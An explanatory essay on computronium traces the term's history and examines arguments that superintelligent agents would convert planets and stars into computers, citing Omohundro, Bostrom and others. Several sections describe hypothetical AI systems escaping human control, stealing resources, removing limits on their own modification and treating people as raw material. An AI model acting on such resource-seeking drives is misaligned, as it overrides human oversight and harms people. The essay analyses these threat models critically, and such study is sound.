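# Computronium: Would Advanced Agents Turn Planets and Stars into Computers?

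## What computronium is and what is claimed about it

Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows. Nobody knows how close engineers could get to the physical limits. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd derived several of these limits and warned that designers may never reach them, however ingenious they become. Writers also use the term computronium loosely for any matter turned into computing machinery, and most arguments about it need only this loose sense.

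Those arguments concern superintelligences, meaning agents far better than any human at nearly every mental task. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, whether a program, a person or an alien civilisation. Many people who write about superintelligence expect a sufficiently powerful agent to take apart planets, and perhaps stars, and rebuild them as computers, almost regardless of what it wants. This is the conversion claim. Others think most agents would stop long before that point or never begin.

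### Where the word comes from

Computronium is usually credited to Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and dated to 1991. Ball (2014), in *Programmable matter kicks off*, notes that people often trace "programmable matter" to a paper the two published that year in Physica D. In August 1991, Ivan Amato wrote about the idea in Science under the headline "Speculating in Precious Computronium". The word is a little older, though. Science News published a feature called *Computronium*, subtitled "The 'Element' That Imitates", in February 1990.

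Margolus and Toffoli had in mind a way of building computers. They worked on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each hold a few bits and update them by the same rule, based only on nearby cells. *Crystalline Computation* (Margolus 1999) describes one such rule, which runs on a checkerboard where each square holds a one or a zero. A cell flips if exactly two of its four neighbours hold a one, and the machine alternates between updating the black squares and the white squares. Applying the rule twice in a row to the same colour restores the earlier pattern, so the process can run backwards.

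The reason for computing this way is that physics is also local, meaning that a piece of matter responds only to what is next to it. Margolus (1993) argued in *CAM-8* that only machines that copy this feature can reach the greatest density of computation physics allows, because a small region of their hardware can stand for a small region of the problem, with neighbouring regions of the problem side by side in the machine. He, Toffoli and others built the CAM-8 computer on this plan. A prototype with roughly the same parts as a cheap workstation updated about 3 billion one-bit cells a second, comparable to the best supercomputer results reported for problems of this type.

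Chen (2021) reports that Margolus and Toffoli coined "programmable matter" to describe CAM-8. In *Programmable matter as a cyber-physical conjugation*, Bourgeois, Piranda and colleagues quote Toffoli's definition of the term, which is about "the most efficient use of this matter as a computational medium".

Engineers now use "programmable matter" mostly in a different sense, for materials that change shape or stiffness on command, such as the swarms of tiny robots that a group at Carnegie Mellon University hopes to form into cups and spanners. Ball reads some of this newer meaning into the 1991 paper, describing small objects that rearrange themselves. That seems to be a mistake, or at least a later emphasis. In the papers Margolus wrote in the 1990s, the grid stays fixed and only the data move, and Bourgeois and colleagues also treat Toffoli's original meaning as quite different from self-rearranging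 material.

"Computronium" kept the computing sense. In his 1999 chapter, Margolus predicted that the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future would be large crystals of identical computing elements, with all the irregularity in the program. If the elements were the size of molecules, he wrote, a small chunk of "this computronium" would outperform all the computers that existed then combined. The use he mentioned was simulating fluid flow.

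Futurists saw the passage before the book came out. In November 1998 a member of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, asked Eugene Leitl where he had found the word, and Leitl (1998) replied with the paragraph from a preprint. Three years later Yudkowsky (2001) posted a glossary of transhumanist terms that defined computronium as matter transformed into a computer "of the maximum physically achievable efficiency". He added that what qualifies depends on the technology one is willing to imagine. A nanocomputer made of sliding molecular rods was probably too crude for him, since each of its basic elements would take hundreds or thousands of atoms, and he suggested exotic substances like neutronium instead. Max Tegmark's *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014) uses the word more broadly, for the most general substance that can process information as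 a computer, with no requirement that it do so especially well.

Margolus described a design, while Yudkowsky described a limit. Designs can be improved until they reach that limit, and after that the only way to compute faster is to use more computronium. Ray Kurzweil made this point in a passage that *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reproduces, arguing that a computer's power depends on its mass and its efficiency. The conversion claim is about where an agent would get the extra mass.

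### Three statements that travel together

The conversion claim sounds like a single prediction. It contains three statements, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others:

- **Usefulness.** More computation would help the agent get what it wants.
- **Pursuit.** The agent would actually go after more computation.
- **Scale.** It would keep going until it had turned planets or stars into computers.

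Fox's *Computronium*, a wiki entry for readers interested in AI alignment, merges all three statements in one clause. Its example is an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and which "would convert all available mass to computronium". The entry extends this idea to many other goals, provided that more computing power makes the agent better at reaching its goal and that the matter, time and effort put into computers would not be better used on the goal directly. The earliest version says that computronium "may result" when these two conditions hold, while a later revision says that it may be valuable to attaining the goal. The revision replaces a prediction about what happens to matter with a claim about what would be useful to the agent, and the two conditions support only the claim about usefulness.

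An agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it. Most pupils would do better with a private tutor, but most never look for one because the idea does not occur to them, they have other things to do, or their parents have said no. An agent that does pursue something may want only a limited amount of it. A shop that gains from a second computer may gain from a tenth and have no use for a millionth.

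Arguments that advanced agents would pursue computing power because it is useful usually rely on a theory of how ideal agents choose. An expected-utility maximiser gives every possible outcome a score, multiplies each score by its probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a traveller gives catching her flight 100 points and missing it 0. A taxi would get her there in time with probability 0.99, and its fare is worth 5 points to her. A free bus would get her there in time with probability 0.90. The taxi scores 99 − 5 = 94 and the bus 90, so she takes the taxi. She will pay for any improvement in her odds, however small, that is worth more to her than its price. A machine that chose this way would, almost automatically, pursue extra processors that improved its odds of reaching its goals, as long as the improvement was worth more to it than what it gave up to get them.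 People do not choose this way with much consistency, and much of the dispute is about whether advanced agents would.

The step from pursuing computation to pursuing it on a vast scale is weaker, and it depends a good deal on how the agent scores outcomes. An agent has a bounded utility if its score can never rise above some fixed ceiling, as with an exam mark. Suppose each hour of revision halves the marks a student is still missing, so that after *h* hours she can expect 100 × (1 − 2^−h), which is 50 after one hour, 75 after two and 87.5 after three. The mark never reaches 100, but another hour always adds something. The eleventh hour adds only about a twentieth of a mark, so she will stop unless she gives up nothing by continuing. A ceiling therefore makes additional computation worth less and less without making it worthless, and whether the agent continues depends on what it must give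 up to get more. A satiable agent, by contrast, gains nothing, or almost nothing, from resources beyond some amount, like a person who wants a cup of tea and has one.

Scale also depends on what other agents are present. A singleton is a single decision-maker, or a group so well coordinated that it acts as one, with no serious rival. It is like a farmer alone on an island, who can plough all the land or leave half as woodland without a neighbour taking it. If several farmers share a valley, some may want more land only because the others might get it first, and some may want more but be unable to take it. A prediction about what one unopposed agent would do with the solar system therefore does not carry over unchanged to several agents who watch each other.

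### Computation as a means and as an end

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. A man saves money to buy a train ticket to see his sister. Seeing her is the final goal, and the money and the ticket are instrumental. If she turns up at his door, he no longer needs the ticket. Instrumental goals lose their value once the final goal is secure or a better way to reach it appears.

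For most goals, computation is only a means. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It has good reason to build computers early on, since it needs to design factories, plan mines and foresee trouble. But the matter in those computers could be made into paperclips, so once further thinking would no longer add to the total, its best move is to melt them down. The finished universe would then contain very little computronium. The computers might last a very long time before that, and their eventual removal would matter little to anyone whose planet was used to build them. Still, the forecast that advanced agents would build a great deal of computing machinery is separate from the forecast that the universe ends up as computing machinery.

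The mathematical AI in Fox's entry is a less obvious case. Fox picked it because a purely mathematical goal is entirely a matter of computation and so shows the idea most directly. But the AI's goal is the proof, and the computing is still a means to it.

Computation is an end when somebody values the computing itself or something that consists of computing. Fox names Hugo de Garis, who wrote *The Artilect War* (2005), and Yudkowsky before 2001 as two people who valued intelligence for its own sake in their theories. On such a view, converting all matter into computronium running an artificial mind could be good, since nothing else would provide as much room for intelligence. The same holds for an agent that wants there to be as many digital minds (minds that run on computers) as possible. Such an agent has no later use for the matter, so computronium is the final state, apart from whatever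 the agent keeps for power plants, shielding and fuel. But valuing computation for its own sake doesn't determine how much of it an agent wants. For example, somebody who wants a single digital copy of one grandmother wants computation as an end, and might need only a modest data centre.

### Matter to build with, energy to run on

A computer needs matter, because switches and memory cells take up room. The first physical limit Anders Sandberg lists in an essay on hypothetical planet-sized computers is that each element has a finite size, so a given volume can hold only so many. A computer also needs free energy, which is energy that can still do work. For example, a tub of hot water and a tub of cold water can drive an engine until they reach the same temperature, after which the lukewarm water still contains plenty of energy but can't drive the engine. Running a computer uses up free energy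 and produces waste heat, which the computer must get rid of.

Erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This minimum does not apply to a machine that never erases anything, which is why Margolus cared so much about rules that can be run backwards. He expected three-dimensional machines of this kind to avoid the trouble ordinary ones have getting rid of heat. How much energy a kilogram of computronium would need is therefore an open question, and the answer depends on the design.

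A few figures give the proportions:

| Quantity | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Mass of the Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg |
| Mass of the Sun | 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg |
| Power output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W |
| Share of that output the Earth intercepts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W |
| Humanity's power use | 2 × 10¹³ W |

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. It blocks the light falling on a disc of radius *R* = 6.4 × 10⁶ m, and at the Earth's distance sunlight has spread over a sphere of radius *d* = 1.5 × 10¹¹ m, so the share is π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Humanity uses power equal to roughly one part in 8,500 of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and about one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output.

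Matter and energy are also spread very unevenly. If an agent turned the entire Earth into processors and ran them on the sunlight the Earth now receives, each kilogram would get about 3 × 10⁻⁸ watts. A human brain uses around 14 watts per kilogram. The Sun's whole output would give the same processors about 64 watts per kilogram. An agent short of energy would therefore do better to put thin collectors around the Sun than to dig up a planet. An agent that did dig up a planet would need the collectors, or some other large source of power, to run much of what it built. But a star also stores fuel, so an agent that wanted to compute for as long as possible might prefer to take the Sun apart and burn its hydrogen slowly rather than let it shine.

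## The view that nearly any goal makes computation worth having

Much of the case for the conversion claim goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he used the example of a chess robot to argue that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. He expected any sufficiently advanced AI system to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them.

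### A robot that only wants to win at chess

A robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players needs computers to run on, and money would help it pay for chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, concluded that it would therefore try to get more of both. Nothing in its goal counts against theft, so it might break into computers or rob banks.

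The reasoning applies to more than chess. Whatever an agent does, it needs room, time, matter and free energy. Omohundro argued in the 2008 paper that an agent with more of them could do better at nearly any goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses this argument as its central example. Omohundro also expected agents to hurry, because an agent that gets resources early can use them for longer and keep others from having them. He expected agents to want to reach space first for the same reason, since most resources are there.

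Computing power is useful for more things than most resources are, because an agent uses it to decide what to do with everything else. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) made a similar point about self-improvement. If a system finds a better algorithm or a faster way to learn, it spends effort on the discovery once and performs better for the rest of its existence. He therefore expected such systems to treat any barrier against modifying themselves as a problem to solve.

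The robot may still do best by putting only some of its matter into processors. Omohundro expected agents to follow what he called the resource balance principle, dividing resources among their parts so that a little extra would do equal good in any of them. Suppose the robot has 100 tonnes of matter to divide between processors and chess tables. Each tonne of tables hosts one game an hour, and with *c* tonnes of processors the robot wins a fraction *c*/(*c* + 10) of its games. It wins the most games with about 23 tonnes of processors and 77 tonnes of tables. If it had 10,000 tonnes of matter, it would do best with about 306 tonnes of processors. That is 13 times as much computing machinery, but only 3 per cent of its matter instead of 23.

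An agent can put more of its matter into computing if it can do in software what it would otherwise do with objects. A robot whose goal can be met by simulated games needs no tables, so all its matter can go into processors. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) expected the drive for efficiency to lead agents to atomically precise structures, reversible computation and "the virtualization of the physical". Matter rebuilt this way would be close to computronium in the strict sense.

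All of this assumes an agent that makes every improvement whose benefits outweigh the resources it takes, and Omohundro argued for this assumption too. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Markets and natural selection tend to eliminate inconsistencies like this when a competitor is already exploiting them. Omohundro expected a system that can redesign itself to anticipate its other inconsistencies and remove them too, if that doesn't take too many resources, until it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser.

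The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was less persuaded by a version of this argument about beliefs. A bookmaker can take money from somebody whose probabilities are inconsistent. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being somewhat inconsistent, and it saves some effort. So how strong a reason an agent has to become perfectly consistent depends on how much its inconsistencies harm it.

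Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the resource argument to a conditional. Somebody who wants to play good chess should try to get more resources if having them would improve their play. This is hard to deny, but it applies only when more resources would help. The argument extends to turning planets into computers only if extra resources keep helping however many the agent already has, and if the benefit exceeds what the agent gives up to get them. Bostrom argues for both conditions in his paper.

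### Why an agent without rivals would keep expanding

Bostrom's version, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some instrumental goals would help agents with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want, not because they feel a drive to do it.

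Better thinking is one of these goals, since an agent that makes better decisions is more likely to succeed. But Bostrom added several qualifications. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Information that will never change its decisions is worthless to it, unless it values knowledge for its own sake. Thinking also takes time and processing power. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He was confident that an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly in one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes.

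An agent in that position would also want better technology. Bostrom thought a superintelligent singleton would probably develop very precise manufacturing and von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials they find. He also listed reasons it might not develop a particular technology, for example that the technology might take more resources to develop than it was worth, or might make it easier for parts of the singleton to rebel.

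Bostrom raised an argument that an advanced agent might seek only modest resources, then rejected it on two grounds. The argument was that people collect far more than they need partly to gain status, friends and mates, so an agent with nobody to impress might be content with enough computers to run its mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world.

The first was that the value of resources depends on technology. Uranium was almost useless to a medieval farmer. Bostrom argued that an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into something that serves almost any goal. More computers could run its mind faster or for longer, or run simulated people and whole simulated civilisations. It could use other matter for backups and defences. Projects like these could easily use up more than one planet.

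His other reason was that the agent would need to commit few resources. Once it can build a probe that copies itself, it needs only one successful launch, because each probe builds its successors from local material. If every probe makes two new ones, the 37th generation has 137 billion members, roughly one for every star in the Milky Way on the lower estimates of the galaxy's star count.

Bostrom then argued that even an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet would have reason to send out probes. It could use distant matter to build computers that work out better ways of using the home planet, and to build defences around it. Each additional star would help less than the one before, but the agent would give up almost nothing by continuing, since it doesn't care what happens to a distant star and the probes are already on their way. Bostrom concluded that the agent might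 well keep expanding indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns. He argued on the same grounds that an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep checking them, and that an impatient agent wouldn't stop either, because it would care less about what it gives up in the future as well as what it gains.

The home-planet case is powerful because it doesn't require an agent that wants ever more of anything. But it leads to an unusual version of the conversion claim, in which the home planet is the one place the agent has good reason not to fill with processors. Computers at even the nearest star could help with long-range planning but not with an emergency at home, because their signals would take more than four years to arrive.

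Bostrom himself set limits on this view. Expansion may not be worth the resources it takes if an agent has no easy way of collecting and using more. An agent with equally powerful competitors may find that they have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom wrote that uncertainty about such rivals raises strategic questions that nobody fully understands yet. He also thought that one could predict an agent's general instrumental aims but not its particular actions. He predicted a sphere of infrastructure spreading outwards at some fraction of the speed of light, but he didn't say how much of it would be computers.

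### One more joule

Arbital's entry gives a more exact condition, under which an agent will use all the energy it can reach if, for every plan, there is another that uses one more joule and has a higher expected score. For a paperclip maximiser, the better plan makes more paperclips. For an agent that only wants a certain button to stay pressed, the better plan may use up another star to raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. This agent is insatiable even though its utility is bounded (a probability can't exceed 1).

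To be convergent, a strategy must also have no alternative that would serve most goals better; beating doing nothing is not enough. You could reach San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket, but you wouldn't if another were available for $400. "Acquire resources" is so general that it is hard to think of a better alternative, whereas "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is easy to improve on. Turning the Earth into processors is somewhere in between. An argument for acquiring resources in general gives it some support, but leaves open whether the agent would do better to build something else or start somewhere else.

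Specific plans are still informative because they give a minimum for how well the agent will do. Arbital's example is a paperclip maximiser that could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reaches. Anyone who expects it to do something gentler has to explain how the gentler plan would produce even more paperclips. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the agent would trade with people and respect their property. Bostrom noted that people are themselves physical resources, so such an agent might use them as material without being hostile to them.

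How many goals count as "nearly any" is harder to specify. Arbital suggests taking all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as a scoring rule, discarding those that are too slow or unwieldy to use, and calling a strategy convergent if it looks best for at least 90 per cent of the rest. This test relies on intuition rather than an actual count. It also concerns possible goals, and the people who build advanced agents won't pick goals at random. The entry likewise says that the thesis describes a default and doesn't forecast what anyone will build.

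### Thinking first and making things later

*Prediction*, a blog post published by April 2023, predicts that any AI that escapes human control will turn the Earth into a giant computer, whatever its goal. Its example is an agent that wants as many squiggles as possible, where squiggles, like paperclips, stand for any pointless object.

The agent could start making squiggles immediately with the technology it has. But better technology might let it use almost all the matter in the reachable universe instead of one planet's worth, and there may be better plans it hasn't thought of. Another superintelligence with a different goal might also exist and get in its way. These are all reasons for the agent to become more intelligent before doing anything else, which requires more computers. It has no deadline, so it loses little by waiting. Since it can never be completely certain that it has no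 rivals, it always has some reason to keep increasing its intelligence. According to the post, it would start making squiggles only once further thinking would reduce its chance of making as many as possible in the time left. That might take millions or even billions of years.

An agent could make more squiggles by thinking first. Suppose it has 100 billion years to make them at a steady rate. If it spends the first million years thinking, it loses 0.001 per cent of its total output, so the delay is worthwhile if it improves the rate by more than about that much. Arbital similarly argues that an agent that is going to invest in technology should do so early, because it can then use each invention more often.

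This is a good argument for thinking early, but the agent could launch a probe on its first day and think while the probe travels. The possibility of rivals is as much a reason to seize matter quickly as to think for longer, since, as Omohundro pointed out, whoever gets there first can keep others out. The agent could do both by taking matter early and deciding later what to make of it. In the meantime, processors would be an obvious use for it.

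The argument about uncertainty goes too far, though. An expected-utility maximiser can't completely rule out a hidden rival, but it doesn't need to. If it thinks the chance of such a rival is one in a trillion trillion, another century of preparation will probably lose it more squiggles than it saves.

One reader of the post pointed out that no amount of intelligence will beat a human chess master who starts with a big enough advantage, and suggested that an agent with a simple goal might soon learn everything relevant to it. The reply was that some tasks, such as predicting the future or calculating the digits of pi, can always be done better with more computing power. That seems right, but this matters to a squiggle maximiser only if the maximiser has such a task and doing it better keeps producing more squiggles.

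Another reader objected that the Earth is a bad shape for a computer. A sphere has the smallest possible surface for its volume, so a solid planet of processors would have great trouble shedding heat. Processors built from asteroids and placed in orbit around the Sun would have plenty of energy and be easier to cool. The reply was that the post meant only the Earth's surface, and that covering it with processors would be a step toward something larger. For people, the result might be the same as if the whole planet were converted. But if orbit is the better place for computers, the agent would start with the Earth only because it is nearby, and that matters less as the agent's technology improves.

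### Taking the Sun apart

For an agent that wanted as much computation as possible, the Sun would be a far larger target than the Earth. Lloyd showed that a computer's operations per second can't exceed a limit proportional to its energy, and almost all the energy in ordinary matter is in its mass. The limit for one kilogram is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The maximum memory of a computer also rises with its energy. A machine that computes reversibly doesn't need to use up its energy, so an agent with such machines would need energy mainly as material for building computers. The Sun has about 330,000 times the mass of the Earth, and no other star is within four light-years.

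*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) treats energy and free energy as separate resources for computing, along with time and entropy. An agent short of free energy would want to put collectors around the Sun to gather its light, but one short of total energy would want the Sun itself.

People who favour taking the Sun apart argue that even a cautious agent that hadn't decided what to do with it would have reason to do so, because leaving the Sun alone also uses it up. The Sun turns about 4 million tonnes of mass into light every second, and nearly all of that light is lost to space. An agent that built machines out of the Sun could later turn them into other things. On this view, a careful singleton would dismantle the Sun to keep its options open, and competing agents would do so to get ahead.

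The point about reversibility is good, but it gives the agent little reason to hurry. In 10,000 years the Sun radiates less than a billionth of its mass and fuses about a ten-millionth of it, so an agent could spend that long deciding and lose almost nothing. The agent also couldn't undo everything, because it could put the hydrogen back together but couldn't bring back the life that had depended on sunlight.

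Pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take as much energy as it radiates in tens of millions of years. To finish in 10,000 years, the agent would need thousands of times the Sun's present power output. The Sun has enough fuel for this, since fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,000 kilograms off its surface, before any losses. The agent would still need a vast number of reactors and a way to cool them.

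The more serious weakness is that the argument assumes computronium working at Lloyd's limit, where only the amount of energy matters and hydrogen is as good as anything else. An agent that built processors from molecules would want elements like carbon and silicon, and the Sun is about 98 per cent hydrogen and helium. The remaining 2 per cent or so is still several thousand times the mass of the Earth, so the Sun would be attractive either way. But such an agent would probably use the rocky planets, moons and asteroids first, since they are largely solid and much easier to take apart.

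### What every version assumes

These arguments start in different places, but all of them rely on the same assumptions:

- The agent chooses plans by their expected results, and does so consistently enough that even a small improvement changes what it does.
- More resources always make a better plan possible, however many the agent already has. An agent that could finish its goal, and had nothing to gain from making more certain of it, would be an exception.
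- The agent cares about results that are far enough in the future for a large investment to pay off.
- It has, or can develop, technology that makes the next planet or star cheap compared with what it adds.
- Nothing the agent values counts against using the matter. Somebody who treasures a particular oak tree won't cut it down for wood, as Arbital observes, even if most other goals would recommend it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.
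- Nobody is able to stop it.

These assumptions would lead an agent to gather matter and energy on a huge scale, but they don't explain why it would make computers out of them. It would do that only if processors were a better use of the next tonne of matter than anything else it could build, such as factories, defences, power plants or paperclips.

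## The view that computation is where value lies

An agent that values computation for its own sake has a reason to turn each additional tonne of matter into a computer. An agent need not be strange or hostile to do this. One that wanted as many happy people as possible might also take planets apart, if it believed that people could live inside computers.

The argument from good values to computronium has four steps:

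1. Minds can run on computers, and their lives can be as good as human lives.
2. A digital mind can need far less matter and energy than a biological person.
3. Another good life always makes the world better, however many good lives there already are.
4. Starlight that nobody uses, and matter that houses nobody, are therefore a loss.

The conclusion also assumes that no other civilisation will use the stars, and that the stars aren't worth more as they are.

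### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space colonization. He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. From Robert Bradbury's work on hypothetical star-powered computers he took 10⁴² operations per second for each star, and he put the human brain at 10¹⁷ or less. One star could run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom repeated the calculation without digital minds. With ten billion biological people around each star, every second of delay still loses more than ten trillion lives.

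On these figures, a star supports a million billion times as many digital people as biological ones. The gap is so large mainly because the digital population uses all the star's light, while ten billion people on a planet can use only the small fraction that falls on it. Very little of the gap comes from digital minds being efficient. If 10²⁵ of them shared the Sun's output, each would get 38 watts, about twice what a living brain uses.

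Biological people could also use all the Sun's light, by living in orbiting habitats. If each needed 10 kilowatts of sunlight, enough to grow their food at an efficiency of 1 per cent, the Sun could feed about 4 × 10²² of them, only 260 times fewer than the digital population of 10²⁵. But they would run out of matter before they ran out of light. The Earth's mass would provide about 160 kg per person for body, air, soil and walls, while each digital mind would get 0.6 kg, which might be enough for a machine that does the work of a brain.

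So on Bostrom's figures, the case for digital minds rests more on matter than on energy. Better computers could change that. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considered machines that run copies of animal nervous systems on far less energy than the animals use, and physics seems to allow them. At room temperature, 38 watts could power about 10²² bit erasures a second, 100,000 times the number of operations Bostrom allowed for a brain.

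Bostrom argued that cutting the risk of never reaching the stars by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and a ten-million-year delay loses less than 1 per cent of what they could provide. This makes the argument a poor reason for rapid conversion. An agent that accepted it would want to use the stars eventually, but it could first spend a very long time checking that it was right about digital minds without losing much.

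Bostrom also thought the argument applied well beyond utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by total wellbeing. Someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty can count those instead of happiness. The conclusion still follows if a good life counts just as much however many others there are, and if lives in the distant future count as much as lives now. He thought both conditions could be loosened somewhat, as long as a significant part of what matters still adds up in this way.

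### Making the universe intelligent

Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, divided history into stages in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Each stage uses the previous one's way of handling information to build the next. Physics and chemistry led to life, life to brains, and brains to technology. In the fifth epoch people merge with their technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy "to provide an optimal level of computation". His 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer* uses the word "computronium" for what ordinary matter becomes in the last epoch.

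Kurzweil describes the spread of an intelligence descended from ours, not a machine with a narrow goal that pushes people aside, and he thinks the result is good. When an interviewer asked him whether expanding intelligence was an end in itself (*The technology of universal intelligence*, What Is Enlightenment?, 2003), he compared the question to asking about the purpose of life and answered, "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself".

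That is a hesitant answer to the question that the argument from value depends on. Kurzweil's evidence mostly concerns how quickly computing gets cheaper. He estimates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the 2024 book as it did in 2005. This trend bears on whether a civilisation could fill a galaxy with processors, but gives it no reason to do so. Kurzweil also differs from Bostrom about what the processors are for. A galaxy of highly intelligent machines that felt nothing might satisfy someone who values intelligence, but it would be worthless to a utilitarian who cares only about experience.

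### Making the universe happy

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the term in a 2012 essay. He also named its opposite, dolorium, which produces as much pain as possible.

Utilitronium is a broader term, which Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* defines as fairly uniform matter that gives the most of whatever an agent values. For a paperclip maximiser, it is paperclips. Hedonium is utilitronium for somebody who values only pleasure. Hedonium might not be computronium in the strict sense, because a machine that repeats one blissful experience could have that experience wired into it and would be no use for anything else.

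Some utilitarians defend filling the universe with hedonium. They argue that the best thing anyone could do to maximize happiness is to send out von Neumann probes at close to the speed of light to convert all the unthinking matter they meet into hedonium. Enthusiasts call this a shockwave.

Few people find the prospect attractive. The philosopher David Pearce (2019) suggested in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* that one reason is the loss of self. If someone's body became hedonium, the uniform bliss that followed wouldn't seem to be theirs. Even a large increase in a person's ordinary level of happiness, by contrast, would leave most of their memories and values in place. This is a good reason not to want to become hedonium, but it doesn't apply to making hedonium from an asteroid, because an asteroid has no self.

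An agent that valued only happiness might still not make very good hedonium. The economist Philip Trammell (2019) pointed out in *The potatium shockwave* that improving an experience may take more and more work. Suppose robots can get one unit of happiness from a planet with a year's work, and two units with four years' work. In four years they could get four units from four planets or two units from one. They would do better to spread out and settle for mediocre experiences on many planets. They would put more work into the planets they had only if time were limited, so that distant planets offered less and less. Either way, they would convert an enormous amount of matter, but most of it would fall far short of the physical limits.

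A civilisation able to make hedonium could also make dolorium, matter optimised for pain, by mistake or in a war. Shulman argued that pleasure and pain should take about the same energy to produce. Simon Knutsson objected that this leaves out the work of designing the hardware and software, and that machines optimised for pain may be easier to create or need fewer resources. If Knutsson is right, this risk gives an agent that puts extra weight on suffering a reason to be wary of converting anything.

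### Goals that only need arithmetic

Agents with alien goals can also want computation for its own sake. In his 2012 paper on superintelligent motivation, Bostrom argued that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, and gave the example of an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. He thought such an agent would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare, because its goal is simpler. This argument is most persuasive if programmers write the goal in code, and less so for systems that learn from human writing, because their developers don't choose goals by how simple they are.

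Unlike a paperclip maximiser, the pi calculator would never do better by scrapping its computers. There is always another decimal to calculate, so it would keep its processors running as long as it had the energy. It would still need power plants and a lot of memory, since the fast methods people use to calculate pi need more storage for more digits. It could use everything else it owned for computing.

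From a distance, the pi calculator's machines might look just like the ones in Bostrom's supercluster of happy minds. Both agents would surround stars with collectors and fill the space around them with processors, and only their programs would differ. The digits of pi would benefit nobody, so even somebody who thinks a universe of computronium could be wonderful has little reason to be pleased just because an agent is building one.

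### Whether a computer can have a good life

Many philosophers doubt that running the right program is enough to make a machine conscious. John Searle wrote in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything. The usual reply is that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated chess game is a chess game, and a simulated sum gives the right answer. The dispute is over whether this is also true of minds, and nobody has found a test that would settle it.

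According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, even while simulating a brain perfectly. Others would go further and say that a person must be biological, so even a conscious program wouldn't be a person.

These doubts affect what an agent would build much more than how much matter it would use. If Tononi is right, the agent could design hardware whose parts interact in the way his theory requires, and it would need to rearrange just as many planets. If only living brains can be conscious, it could build habitats. Bostrom's estimate for biological people covers this case, and ten trillion lives lost per second of delay is still an enormous loss. In that case the agent would have good reason to use the stars but little reason to turn them into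 computers.

An agent unsure whether digital minds can be conscious might still choose computers. Suppose it thinks the chance is one in a trillion. On Bostrom's figures, a star full of processors would then support an expected 10¹³ good lives at any one time, compared with roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today. An agent that goes by the expected number of good lives would build the computers. If the alternative is orbiting habitats full of people, however, the digital population is only 260 times larger, and the computers are the better choice only if the chance is above about 0.4 per cent. Many people who doubt that machines can be conscious would still put the chance higher.

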